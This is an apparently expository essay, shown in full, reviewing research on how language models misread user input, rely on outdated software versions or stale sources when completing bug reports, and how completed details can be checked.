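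The hidden tests also reflected rules the researchers considered plausible. The participants couldn't ask what those rules were, so they had to guess some of them, as the model would have. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from making people think about each open point, even when they had no extra information. A real user who knows what the program is for might gain more.

People who used no template overestimated their programs' results by about 23 points. The code looked finished, and they had no list of requirements to check it against. People who used the full template underestimated their results by just as much, so the template made them more cautious but not more accurate. When a wrong detail does more harm than a correct one does good, too much caution is usually the less harmful mistake, because it leads users to waste time on checks rather than accept wrong guesses.

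### When a vaguer request works better

Some true statements can mislead a model, contrary to the rule's assumption that a correct detail always helps. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on programming problems before and after removing one constraint from each description. The average share solved fell by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short tasks with little explanation, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose longer descriptions include examples and input formats.

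The change on LiveCodeBench is small because gains partly offset losses. On average, each model lost 38.7 correct solutions and gained 29.4. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city by the shortest route. The description limits roads to 10⁹ units, and an example includes a warning about numbers too large for the program to store. With the road limit in the description, a model based its formula on the longest single road and answered 14. Without it, the model correctly used the longest path through the network and answered 11.

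Akli and colleagues argue that models improved in such cases because the prompt had lost a cue that triggered a memorised but unsuitable solution. That may be true of some problems, since on 14 of them at least two models did better and none did worse. But almost any change to a prompt will turn some wrong answers into right ones. The study also tested prompts with added typing and formatting errors. Judging from its totals, these errors produced 296 new correct solutions across the ten models, while removing a constraint produced 294. Such errors don't remove misleading information, so many of the gains from removing a constraint probably came from chance.

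The longer descriptions also explain why removing a constraint did so little harm on LiveCodeBench. If an example still shows what the deleted sentence said, the model has lost no information. The findings therefore give little reason to leave out information that a task needs, and more reason to avoid adding details that it doesn't need, because even true ones can mislead a model.

### What developers tell their models to do

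The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, it says, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Like the rule above, this directs questions to the assumptions that could do the most damage, but it sets no threshold for asking.

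An earlier version of the document had a more general instruction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and classes it as a guideline. OpenAI says users and developers can override most guidelines, so a company that repairs bug reports overnight could tell the model not to ask questions. Stating assumptions would still be useful there, because it reduces the harm from a wrong guess when nobody can answer a question.

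Anthropic relies more on the model's discretion. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, generally favours good judgment over "strict rules and decision procedures". A fixed cut-off such as *p* = 0.8 would fit poorly with that approach. A model using judgment can consider things the formula leaves out, such as a user who is obviously in a hurry, but outsiders would find it harder to test whether the model has followed the judgment-based approach.

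Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In AM-Bench, two GPT-5.6 models running in OpenAI's Codex harness asked a question in at most 1.4% of runs with unclear constraints. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, asked in 31.9% of runs with a missing goal, so it could ask when it detected a need to. An instruction to ask about risky assumptions has little effect if the model doesn't detect that it is making one.

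## Errors from misreading what the user wrote

A clarifying question seems unnecessary when the user appears to have supplied the detail. In the completed export report, the old laptop is the failing machine, although the user wrote that export had worked there. The error is also easy to miss, because a developer who compares the report with the user's text will find "old laptop" in both.

A model can misread what the user wrote in at least four ways. It can treat the user's guess as a fact, add a conclusion the user didn't draw, keep a value the user has since replaced, or keep an early interpretation after the user has corrected it. The best direct evidence concerns added conclusions and comes from models rewriting people's own texts. Evidence for the other three comes mostly from code fixes, simulated bookings and similar tasks. It shows how these errors could happen when a model completes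 a user's input, but not how often they do.

### A guess repeated as a fact

Suppose the user had added a third sentence to the export report: "Maybe it can't write to my Documents folder any more." The model should record this as the user's suspicion, but it might instead give it as the observed behaviour and add a step for choosing that folder. The developer would then investigate folder permissions without knowing that the user was only guessing.

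Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, found mistakes of this kind in models that fix code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed. Three researchers studied the logs and the code, and traced each failure to the earliest mistake that mattered. They attributed 27 failures, nine per model, to the model following a misleading hint in the GitHub issue or an old "TODO" note in the code.

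One of these reports concerned a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, for drawing ROC curves, which show how a classifier's correct detections and false alarms change as its threshold moves. The function adds an extra threshold above the highest score so that the curve starts where the classifier detects nothing. The reporter suggested, as "a potential workaround", capping thresholds at 1 if no score was higher. Gemini used this cap in its fix, but the library's developers ignored the suggestion and set the extra threshold to infinity.

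According to the researchers, Gemini's cap could keep the curve from starting in the right place. The code in their paper doesn't seem to have that flaw, because it always uses a value above the highest score. When the highest score is exactly 1, the code drops the cap and adds a threshold of 2, which the reporter had wanted to avoid. The hint clearly shaped the fix, but it's less clear that the hint made the fix wrong. The tests may have required the value to be infinity, and the researchers attribute 40 other failures to tests that rejected plausible solutions.

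The 27 failures also don't show that hints do more harm than good. The researchers analysed only failed attempts, which leaves out cases where a hint led to the right fix, and Khatib and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often when a report suggested a fix. Jiang and colleagues recommend telling models to treat hints as untrusted hypotheses and check them against the code, but they didn't test this. A model that only completes a report can avoid the problem more easily by keeping the user's "maybe".

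BugScribe made a related mistake in an actual completion, when it presented a Firefox Focus user's workaround as the trigger of the fault.

### A conclusion the user did not draw

The user of the note-taking program reports that export has failed since an update and that it worked on an old laptop. A model might write, "The latest update broke export," although the user did not say that the update was the cause. The user has also changed machines, so the new laptop could be the cause.

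*The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models add such conclusions. The texts came from the Grand Débat National, a 2019 consultation in which French citizens wrote about taxes, public services, democracy and the environment. Many contributions covered several topics, and a passage on one topic could be hard to understand without the rest. One of four models, picked at random, rewrote each passage as a clear, standalone statement, taking missing context from the rest of the contribution. This is also a completion task, but with opinions instead of bug reports. The researchers instructed the models not to add anything the text didn't express.

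Five graduate students in political science corrected the results. For the last quarter of the contributions, they had to work from the first version a model produced, which kept bad versions in the sample. They changed 26.7% of the versions. The researchers then classified the errors in 100 of the changed versions, 25 from each model.

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added analysis | 72% | A demand for fewer elected officials with lower costs and benefits becomes a claim that this would save a lot of public money |
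| Awkward wording | 13% | The statement begins by announcing that it is clear and self-sufficient |
| Misunderstood or omitted content | 12% | A proposal for an open-source browser loses the idea of involving all European universities |
| Unneeded detail from the contribution | 3% | A call to respect a referendum keeps a complaint about protesters |

In the first example, the citizen might want fewer politicians for reasons other than cost. An analyst counting arguments would then record a concern about public spending that the citizen never expressed. Nobody asked the citizens what they had meant, so the students could tell only that a conclusion was unsupported, not that it was false.

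If each changed version had one main error, about 19% of all the versions contained added analysis (72% of 26.7%). The passages whose rewritten versions needed correction were shorter, averaging 143 characters compared with 203 for the others. The models' versions averaged about 178 characters in both groups, so the models tended to lengthen short passages and condense long ones. The students cut the versions they corrected to an average of 120 characters, often just by deleting text. Models may add the same kind of padding when they have to fill a four-part template from a two-sentence bug report.

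Training a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on the corrected versions reduced the additions. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs and found added analysis in only 2, but 12 misrepresented the passage, mostly by oversimplifying it. By the same calculation as before, the untrained models had misunderstood or omitted something in about 3% of their versions. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged the trained model's outputs themselves, while the 3% figure depends on what the students chose to change. Still, the training may have replaced some wrong-information errors with missing-information ones.

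### A value the user has replaced

Suppose the model asks which version of the program the user has, and the user answers "5". A few messages later the user writes, "Sorry, it's 6. I was looking at the old laptop." If the completed report still gives version 5, the menu paths will probably be wrong too. The result looks like version drift, even though the user supplied the right version.

Two studies from September 2026 examined errors of this kind. In *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), models held simulated conversations about bookings and turned the user's requirements into database searches. The researchers collected cases in which the user had changed a requirement but the model still searched for the old value. They then had the model write the search again without letting it use the words in which the user had stated the old value.

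Hiding the old value repaired 17 of 28 errors by a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters. Two controls, hiding an unrelated value and hiding a random passage of the same length, each repaired 3. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hiding the old value repaired 47 of 121 errors, compared with 9 and 8 for the two controls. The old value was therefore a cause of many, but not all, of these errors.

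The samples and models were small, and the errors were uncommon. Qwen made 29 of these errors in 753 cases where the user had changed a value (one had no suitable control), and Llama made 121 in 884. Leaving information out was a much bigger problem. In just 500 of the 6,000 simulated conversations, Qwen omitted a requirement from its searches 687 times. Hiding the old value isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know which value was obsolete before they could hide it.

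In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to use an obsolete value if someone mentions it again. They wrote 180 conversations in which stored information changes. Each later includes a statement that an old value is obsolete, either long before the final question or shortly before it. Moving this statement closer to the question raised the number of answers with an old value from 39 to 50 for Qwen2.5-7B, an increase of 6.1 percentage points. The number fell from 7 to 5 for Llama 3.1 8B and was zero in both positions for GPT-4o.

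The effect was larger in a separate test with 600 pairs of conversations about personal preferences, where Qwen's share of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o again gave no old answers. The effect may therefore be limited to some weak models, and its size depends heavily on the test.

In one conversation, the user's preferred way of learning changed from visual material to reading, and the user later mentioned that "visual" was no longer current. Qwen still answered "visual". A user who writes "it's 6, not 5" also repeats the wrong value, so even a clear correction could lead a weak model to use that value.

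When Qwen answered with a user's old preference, its internal state still contained information about the current one. A simple classifier that read this state gave the current preference an average probability of 85%. Restating the current preference just before the question raised Qwen's accuracy from 38% to 88% on 960 preference conversations. A repair system could restate the user's latest answers before writing the report, but it would first have to identify them. The program that identified the current preferences in this study relied on the conversations' fixed wording.

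Stronger models handle simple corrections well. After one value had changed 256 times, GPT-4o gave an outdated value in 32 of 36 conversations, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36. More recent models failed on much harder material. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations, in which later operations depended on the results of earlier ones, and asked what a particular place contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the researchers listed the final contents.

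A strong model is more likely to misread what the user wrote in a long discussion where people keep changing settings, versions and test machines than in one where the user corrects a version number once, which is much easier to follow.

### An interpretation that outlives its correction

Suppose a user describes a program as "broken" and the model takes this to mean that it crashes. The model drafts a bug report in which the developer's steps are to wait for the program to close and then collect the crash log. The user explains that the program keeps running but produces no file. The model corrects the observed behaviour but not the steps, so the developer waits for a crash that doesn't happen.

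*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the review is about why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the polished tone meant for a board.

To test how common this is, the researchers generated 290 writing, planning and coding tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a clarification. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each final output did what the user asked.

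| How the model received the information | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the user's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in every version, so its lower success rate doesn't seem to come from ignoring them. The crash report has the same pattern, since it describes the fault correctly but gives steps written for a different fault.

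When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded in 69.3% of writing tasks but only 24.4% of coding tasks. The judge also found about twice as many traces of the abandoned interpretation in the code. The researchers suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, whereas in prose it is easier to edit out. Another possible explanation is that the coding tasks were harder. If the researchers are right, steps to reproduce a bug should behave more like code than ordinary prose, because each step depends on the ones before it.

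The study's order test shows that order matters but doesn't show why. Traces of the old interpretation didn't consistently increase when the ambiguous request came first, and the researchers don't rule out a general sensitivity to the order of text. They also tested only two models from one family, and one judged its own work. The outputs were memos, plans and programs, so the study provides evidence of a mechanism but doesn't measure errors in completed reports.

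In a smaller, more direct test of the explanation, the researchers told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start again. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no trace of the old interpretation. Most attempts still failed, so leftover assumptions can't have been the main difficulty in these tasks.

Another small comparison suggests that asking a question isn't always enough. Models that answered immediately committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time. Models that asked first never did, but their final outputs still contained traces of a wrong interpretation. The traces disappeared only when the model resolved the ambiguity before writing the whole output from the clarified request. For a bug report, this would mean rewriting all the steps after the user replies instead of editing the draft.

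Summarising a conversation can also make an open question look settled. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of a model's summaries of ambiguous conversations removed the uncertainty. Using summaries in place of the full conversation raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also raised the average score for leftover traces from 0.177 to 0.228. Summarising a long bug discussion before completing the report could have the same benefit and drawback.

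## Errors from another version or an outdated source

A careful reader of the user's original message about exporting can see that the old laptop is the wrong machine. The other two errors in the completed report are harder to catch because a developer who still has version 5 installed would confirm the File menu path, and one who found the old help page would confirm the "Background export" setting.

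The model got the menu path from its training, which is a case of version drift, and accurately repeated the setting from an outdated source. Telling a model to rely only on retrieved documents can prevent version drift if the documents match the user's version, but it makes the model more likely to repeat outdated information from those documents.

### Why the version number matters

Suppose that 60% of the program's users have version 6 and 40% have version 5. If a bug report gives no hint of the version, a model that always writes the version 6 menu path is right 60% of the time. Knowing more about the program can't raise that figure, because the model still wouldn't know which version the user has. Under the earlier assumptions, a guess had to be more than 80% likely to be right, so the model should ask for the version or leave the menu path open.

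Models may not use even the newest releases in their training data, because they tend to favour older ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The models had to write Python code and state which version of each library (a package of ready-made code) it needed. They tended to choose the same few popular releases, which came out 9 to 31 months before each model's training data ended.

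When the models noted a version beside each library in the code, the versions and the code were compatible in only 19.7 to 63.2% of cases, depending on the model, mainly because the chosen version would not install. Compatibility also fell on recent releases of Python, by more than 50 percentage points for some models. It rose on recent releases when the models listed the versions in a separate file instead, possibly because such a file can give a range of versions. These results show which versions the models choose when nobody has specified one, although choosing a library is different from guessing what a user has installed.

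A missing version number also makes retrieval less reliable. Manuals for successive releases use nearly the same words, so a search can rank the wrong one as highly as the right one. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a question about how stable the function assert.CallTracker is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code. Ordinary retrieval returned passages about versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, and the passage about 16.20.2 lists the function as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. If the question hadn't named the version, even a perfect search could not have determined which passage applied.

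The newest source can be wrong for a user who hasn't updated. Someone with version 5 who follows the latest help page would look for the Export command in the Share menu, but version 5 doesn't have it there. For "Background export", the newest page is right for users of both versions. The best source is therefore the newest one that applies to the user's release, and finding it requires knowing the release.

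### Code written for a named release

Naming a software release in a request doesn't guarantee that a model will write code for it. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, using Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. They chose three releases with substantially different commands: 0.43 (April 2023), 1.3 (November 2024) and 2.0 (March 2025). Seventeen models each wrote three programs per release for each of 50 tasks, and every request began by naming the release. The researchers then ran each model's 450 programs on all three releases.

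| Model | Passed on 0.43 | Passed on 1.3 | Passed on 2.0 | Failures from broken imports | Failures from deprecation warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0% | 43.3% | 85.3% | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 26.7% | 70.0% | 15% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.7% | 51.3% | 63.3% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.3% | 18.7% | 29.3% | 56% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.3% | 4.0% | 12.7% | 66% | 8% |
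| Llama 4 Scout | 13.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 72% | 3% |

The pass rates are for code run on the release it was meant for. The last two columns show shares of all of a model's failures, including failures of code run on a different release.

The weaker models failed mostly because of broken imports. A program first loads the parts of the toolkit it needs, and it stops if one has been moved or renamed. The stronger models more often used deprecated interfaces, which still work but produce a warning. In a bug report, a broken import would be like a reference to a menu that doesn't exist, which a developer would notice at once, while a deprecated interface would be like an old command that still works in this release but may be gone in the next.

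The benchmark counts a warning as a failure, so many of the strong models' failures were code that ran but produced a warning. This may account for some of the low scores on 1.3, since the toolkit's developers deprecated many features during the 1.x releases and removed them in 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest other reasons, such as limited training data about 1.3 and its position between an older and a newer style of code. Lack of exposure to 1.3 can't be the whole explanation, because models whose training data extended past the release of 2.0 still passed only 21 to 51% of the time on 1.3.

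Models can also write code for a newer release than the one the user named. When GPT-5.4 worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the code it wrote for version 1.3 passed in 25.3% of runs on that version but 69.3% of runs on version 2.0. The researchers take this as a sign that the system often wrote in the newest style regardless of the version requested.

Rasyidi and Faiz also tested whether models could use documentation to correct the errors. If a program worked on its intended release but failed on a newer one, the model received the code, the error and notes on what had changed, and had one attempt to fix it. Among the 16 models tested under the same conditions, the success rate ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.3 to 0.59 for Grok 4.20. Success varied even more with the target release. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4 repaired all 26 programs that had to run on 2.0, but only 1 of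 the 71 that had to run on 1.3. They think the notes help most when an old command has one clear successor, and less when there are still several overlapping ways to do something.

The tests checked that the code ran and returned a result, but not that it built the right quantum circuit, so the true success rates may be lower. Every request named a release, so the study doesn't measure how much worse models do when the user doesn't name one.

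### Changes an agent could find but doesn't look for

A model with web access could correct its old knowledge by searching for changes. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight models do this when a request gives them no reason to suspect a change. The test used deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each event, a language model wrote a direct question and an indirect request. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. A model failed the indirect test if it recommended Hoare.

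Leaving Hoare out could also be luck. The researchers therefore kept an indirect request only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three of its attempts. They then tested each model on up to 200 deaths and 200 departures. These are the results for the six models that have their own search tools, at a high setting for reasoning effort:

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Departures, direct | Departures, indirect |
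|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

Most of the models could find nearly every change when asked about it directly, but several missed more than a quarter of the deaths when the request depended on them only indirectly. The median gap between direct and indirect accuracy for deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. The models answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

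To find out why, the researchers gave all eight models the same search tool and recorded what they searched for. They put each failure into one of four categories:

- Reasoning error: the model had evidence of the change but still recommended the person.
- Ineffective explicit search: the model searched for whether the person was alive or still in office, but found nothing conclusive.
- Indirect search: the model searched only for something related, such as recent public appearances, that might have revealed the change.
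- No search or an unrelated one: nothing the model looked up could have revealed the change.

For deaths, the last category made up at least 75% of failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort. For departures, the last two categories together made up a median of 50%. The models' instructions included the current date, the end date of their training data, and a direction to search before answering anything time-sensitive. The models evidently didn't treat a request for a list of experts as time-sensitive.

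More effort helped mainly because the models searched more. On requests affected by a death, higher effort reduced failures from missing or unrelated searches by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. With the shared tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search for 68% of these requests at low effort and 23% at high effort. Yet when it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time.

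This is indirect evidence about software, and the test didn't include the newest models of late 2026. Still, a request to write the steps for exporting a note resembles the indirect requests, since nothing in it suggests that the menu has moved. Phukan and colleagues suspect that models check who holds an office more readily than whether someone has died because officeholders change routinely. If so, models may not check the location of a menu that has stayed in one place for years.

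The researchers point out that checking everything would take a lot of work, because each rejected candidate needs a replacement that the agent must also check. They suggest weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it, much like the earlier rule for filling gaps. But an agent that searches will usually find information about the current release, which helps only if the user has that release.

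### What an outdated source does to the answer

Giving a model an old document changes the kind of error it makes. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of five open-source Python projects and found 17 suitable cases where a function's arguments (the values other code must supply to use it) had changed. For each case, they showed a model the current definition, the old one, both or neither, and asked it to complete a short piece of code that used the function. They didn't tell the model which definition was current.

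| What the model saw | Old form used, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Old form used, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current definition | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old definition | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Both, current one first | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Both, old one first | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

Given only the current definition, Qwen used the function correctly in all 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 15. Given only the old definition, Qwen never used it correctly and GPT-4.1 mini did so once.

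The old definition led to 28 outdated answers. In 22 of them, the model omitted an argument that the function now requires. For example, one answer gave chop_cells two arguments when it now takes three. In 5 others, the model kept an argument that the function no longer uses, and in the last it rebuilt the old function. In a bug report, the equivalent of a missing argument would be a missing step that the new release requires. The steps would look complete, even to a developer who checked them against the old manual.

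Without any definition, each model succeeded only once, on a widely used function that it probably knew from training. The old definition could therefore eliminate almost no correct answers. It replaced miscellaneous failures with confident use of a definition that had once been correct. In the earlier table of outcomes, a stale source can move a report from missing information to wrong information without changing the number of successes.

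Adding the current definition cut the outdated answers to 4 in one order and 5 in the other. Finding the current source seems to matter more than where the search ranks it. But about a quarter of the answers were still outdated even with the current definition included.

These rates come from two fairly weak models and very few cases. The researchers excluded two cases that Qwen had failed with the current definition; when those are included, Qwen used the old form in 15 of 19 cases. They call the old-definition condition an upper bound because they told the models to use the retrieved code. That condition doesn't measure how often a real system retrieves something out of date.

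A much larger study from medicine tested models on old and new material labelled with dates. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the newer guideline, each with its year, and asked for an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers.

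Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, kept outdated content in about 100 of its answers (5.9%). This happened in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, but in only 3.0% where it had added a new one. A change of strength leaves most of the old wording valid, so it may be easier to carry over too much. Telling the model to prioritize the newer evidence lowered the overall share to 4.3%.

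Incomplete updates were far more common. Only 58.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers included every clinically important part of the change, and the instruction about priority made no clear difference. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 77.9%. Two doctors reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, including some extra cases of selected types, and judged 144 incomplete, 61 of which they also judged clinically incorrect.

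The share of outdated answers is much lower here than in the code experiment, where the models also had both sources but no dates. Labelling each source probably helps, although the tasks and models differ too much to be sure. Labelling does not seem to prevent a second problem, in which the model drops a condition while updating the text.

### Establishing the version first

Mojang asks people who report Minecraft bugs for their platform or device, the game version and relevant settings, such as add-ons and whether they were in a multiplayer game. A system that completes reports could ask for the same details before writing any steps. Most users can find a version number more easily than answer a question about the program's internals.

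The software version matters more when a model writes the steps to reproduce a crash than when users write their own. Users normally describe the program in front of them, so their steps already fit their version, but a model has no such program in front of it. Soltani, Hermans and Bäck (2020) interviewed 35 developers and surveyed 305, who rated the version as less important than a description of the crash, steps to reproduce it and a stack trace, but that was before models wrote the steps.

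Some evidence suggests that stating the version helps. In earlier trials by Weng and colleagues, requests often named the intended library or release, and strong models then followed the request and ignored misleading retrieved code. The main experiment therefore left such names out. But in the Qiskit results, every request named the release, and even the best models often failed to match it.

Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to choose safe library versions had no meaningful effect. Supplying version constraints from outside substantially reduced known security flaws and incompatibilities, and adding retrieved documentation improved compatibility slightly further. A repair system should therefore get the version from the user or the user's device instead of instructing the model to choose a safe one.

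If nobody can supply the version, the model can write a conditional step: "In version 5, choose File, then Export; in version 6, choose Share, then Export." The step is longer, but a developer can follow it on either release. This works only for differences that the model knows about.

### Filtering sources by version and date

Once the version is known, a system can exclude documents about other releases. VersionRAG, a system by Huwiler and colleagues, uses a model to identify the title and version of each document it stores, and labels every passage with both. A model then identifies the version a question refers to, and the system searches only the passages labeled with that version.

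The researchers tested it on 100 questions about 34 documents for Node.js and two other software projects. Using DeepSeek-R1 70B, it correctly answered all 20 of 20 questions about a specific version, while ordinary retrieval with the same model answered 11. On all 100 questions, it scored 90% and ordinary retrieval scored 58%. Much of the benefit depends on the model, since with the small Llama 3 8B it scored 55% and ordinary retrieval scored 47%.

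VersionRAG also compares successive versions of a document and records what changed. This helped it answer 6 of 10 questions about changes that the documentation doesn't announce, such as when a function disappeared. The other methods answered at most 1. A repair system could use such a record to identify which of its steps depend on the user's version, and so whether it needs to ask for it.

The test is small, and its documents are unusually easy to label because software projects publish a separate manual or list of changes for each release. A wiki such as the one ImproBR used may describe several releases on one page, so a filter would need labels for individual passages. A filter also can't help when the only version information in a report is "since the update".

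Dates are useful for choosing among the pages that apply to the user's release, because the newest of these is most likely to include corrections, such as the withdrawal of the advice about "Background export". Filtering by date first would give users of old releases information meant for newer ones. Weng and colleagues suggest storing the date or revision of each piece of retrieved code, rebuilding the search index when the project changes, and checking that the current version is among the results before the model writes. They didn't test these measures.

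### Checking recorded instructions against the live product

A help page can go out of date when the product it describes changes. Agents have the same problem with skills, which are written instructions they store and reuse for tasks such as publishing a software package. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that looks for skills whose assumptions no longer hold.

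SkillGuard first lists everything in a skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, version numbers and settings. A model then identifies which of these the instructions depend on, such as a version number in an install command rather than one in a comment. SkillGuard checks only those items, using public sources such as lists of published packages. In the researchers' tests, automated checks without this distinction had a false-alarm rate of 40%, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed.

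They also tested detection and repair by type of change. In this test, SkillGuard received a description of what had changed and had to determine whether the skill depended on it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus.

| Type of change | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
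| Move to a new programming interface | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Required package | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Setting | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Deprecated feature | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Login method | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Data format | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Each type had three to nine cases, so one different result would change its percentage by 11 to 33 points. The broad pattern is still plausible, because a changed address or version number is easy to spot and replace, while a new data format may appear only in an example or in ordinary prose.

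Detection was harder without a description of the change. The researchers examined 49 real skills and found that 22 had gone out of date. SkillGuard, checking against live sources, flagged 12 of the 22. It also flagged two skills that the researchers had labelled as current but, on review, judged to be out of date. An alert from such a check is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the lack of an alert is only weak evidence that a skill is current. Running the completed steps would catch more problems, but it requires a working copy of the product. Both kinds of check also have to use the user's release, since the live product may be newer.

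A model repaired stale skills much more often when it was told exactly what had changed. When told only that a skill was stale, it repaired 2 of 20. When SkillGuard identified the failed assumption and its location, the model repaired 25 of 32. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, which isn't clearly worse than 25 of 32 given the small numbers. For most changes, the researchers counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, so these figures don't prove that the repaired instructions work.

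The failed repairs of login methods show that replacing a value is not always enough. Changing "File" to "Share" in the export report is a simple substitution. But if version 6 also required users to sign in before exporting, the model would have to add new steps in the right order, and a check for the old menu name would not show whether any were missing.

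## How to find wrong details in a completed description

Nothing in a completed report shows which of its details are false, so someone has to check them all. The checker can be a person, a program or another model, and the work has six steps:

1. List every detail the model added or reworded.
2. Trace each one to the user's text or to an identified source.
3. Test whether that text or source supports the detail.
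4. Check that the source applies to the user's version and that no newer source has replaced it.
5. Run whatever can be run, on the user's version if possible.
6. Ask the user about the rest.

This order leaves as few questions as possible for the user. But if the report doesn't include the version number, the checker should ask for it at the start, because steps 4 and 5 depend on it.

The table applies the procedure to the three errors in the completed export report. It starts with step 2 because step 1, listing the details, doesn't find any errors by itself.

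| Check | Export is in the File menu (version drift) | The old laptop fails (misread context) | "Background export" must be on (stale source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace it | Caught, unless the checker finds a version 5 manual | Missed, because the user mentions an old laptop | Missed, because the help page exists |
| Test support | Missed if the checker relies on that manual | Caught | Missed |
| Check version and date | Caught if the checker knows the user has version 6 | Missed | Caught if the checker finds the new page |
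| Run it on version 6 | Caught | Missed on a developer's own machine | Missed, because the setting still exists |
| Ask the user | Caught if the user looks at the menu | Caught | Caught if the user knows the setting was off |

The "Background export" step passes the support test because the model copied it accurately from the old help page. Only the version and date check or the user can reveal that the step is wrong.

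An unsupported detail such as "Export produces no file" may still be true, so the checker should mark it as unconfirmed and ask about it instead of deleting it.

### Listing and tracing the details

A checker who judges a sentence as a whole may miss one wrong detail among several. In the completed report, the sentence on observed behaviour gives the time the fault began, the machine and the missing file, and only the machine is wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and counts the sentence as faithful only if the source supports all of them.

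Models can reliably make lists of claims, at least from ordinary prose. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer it came from and three claims that the model had missed.

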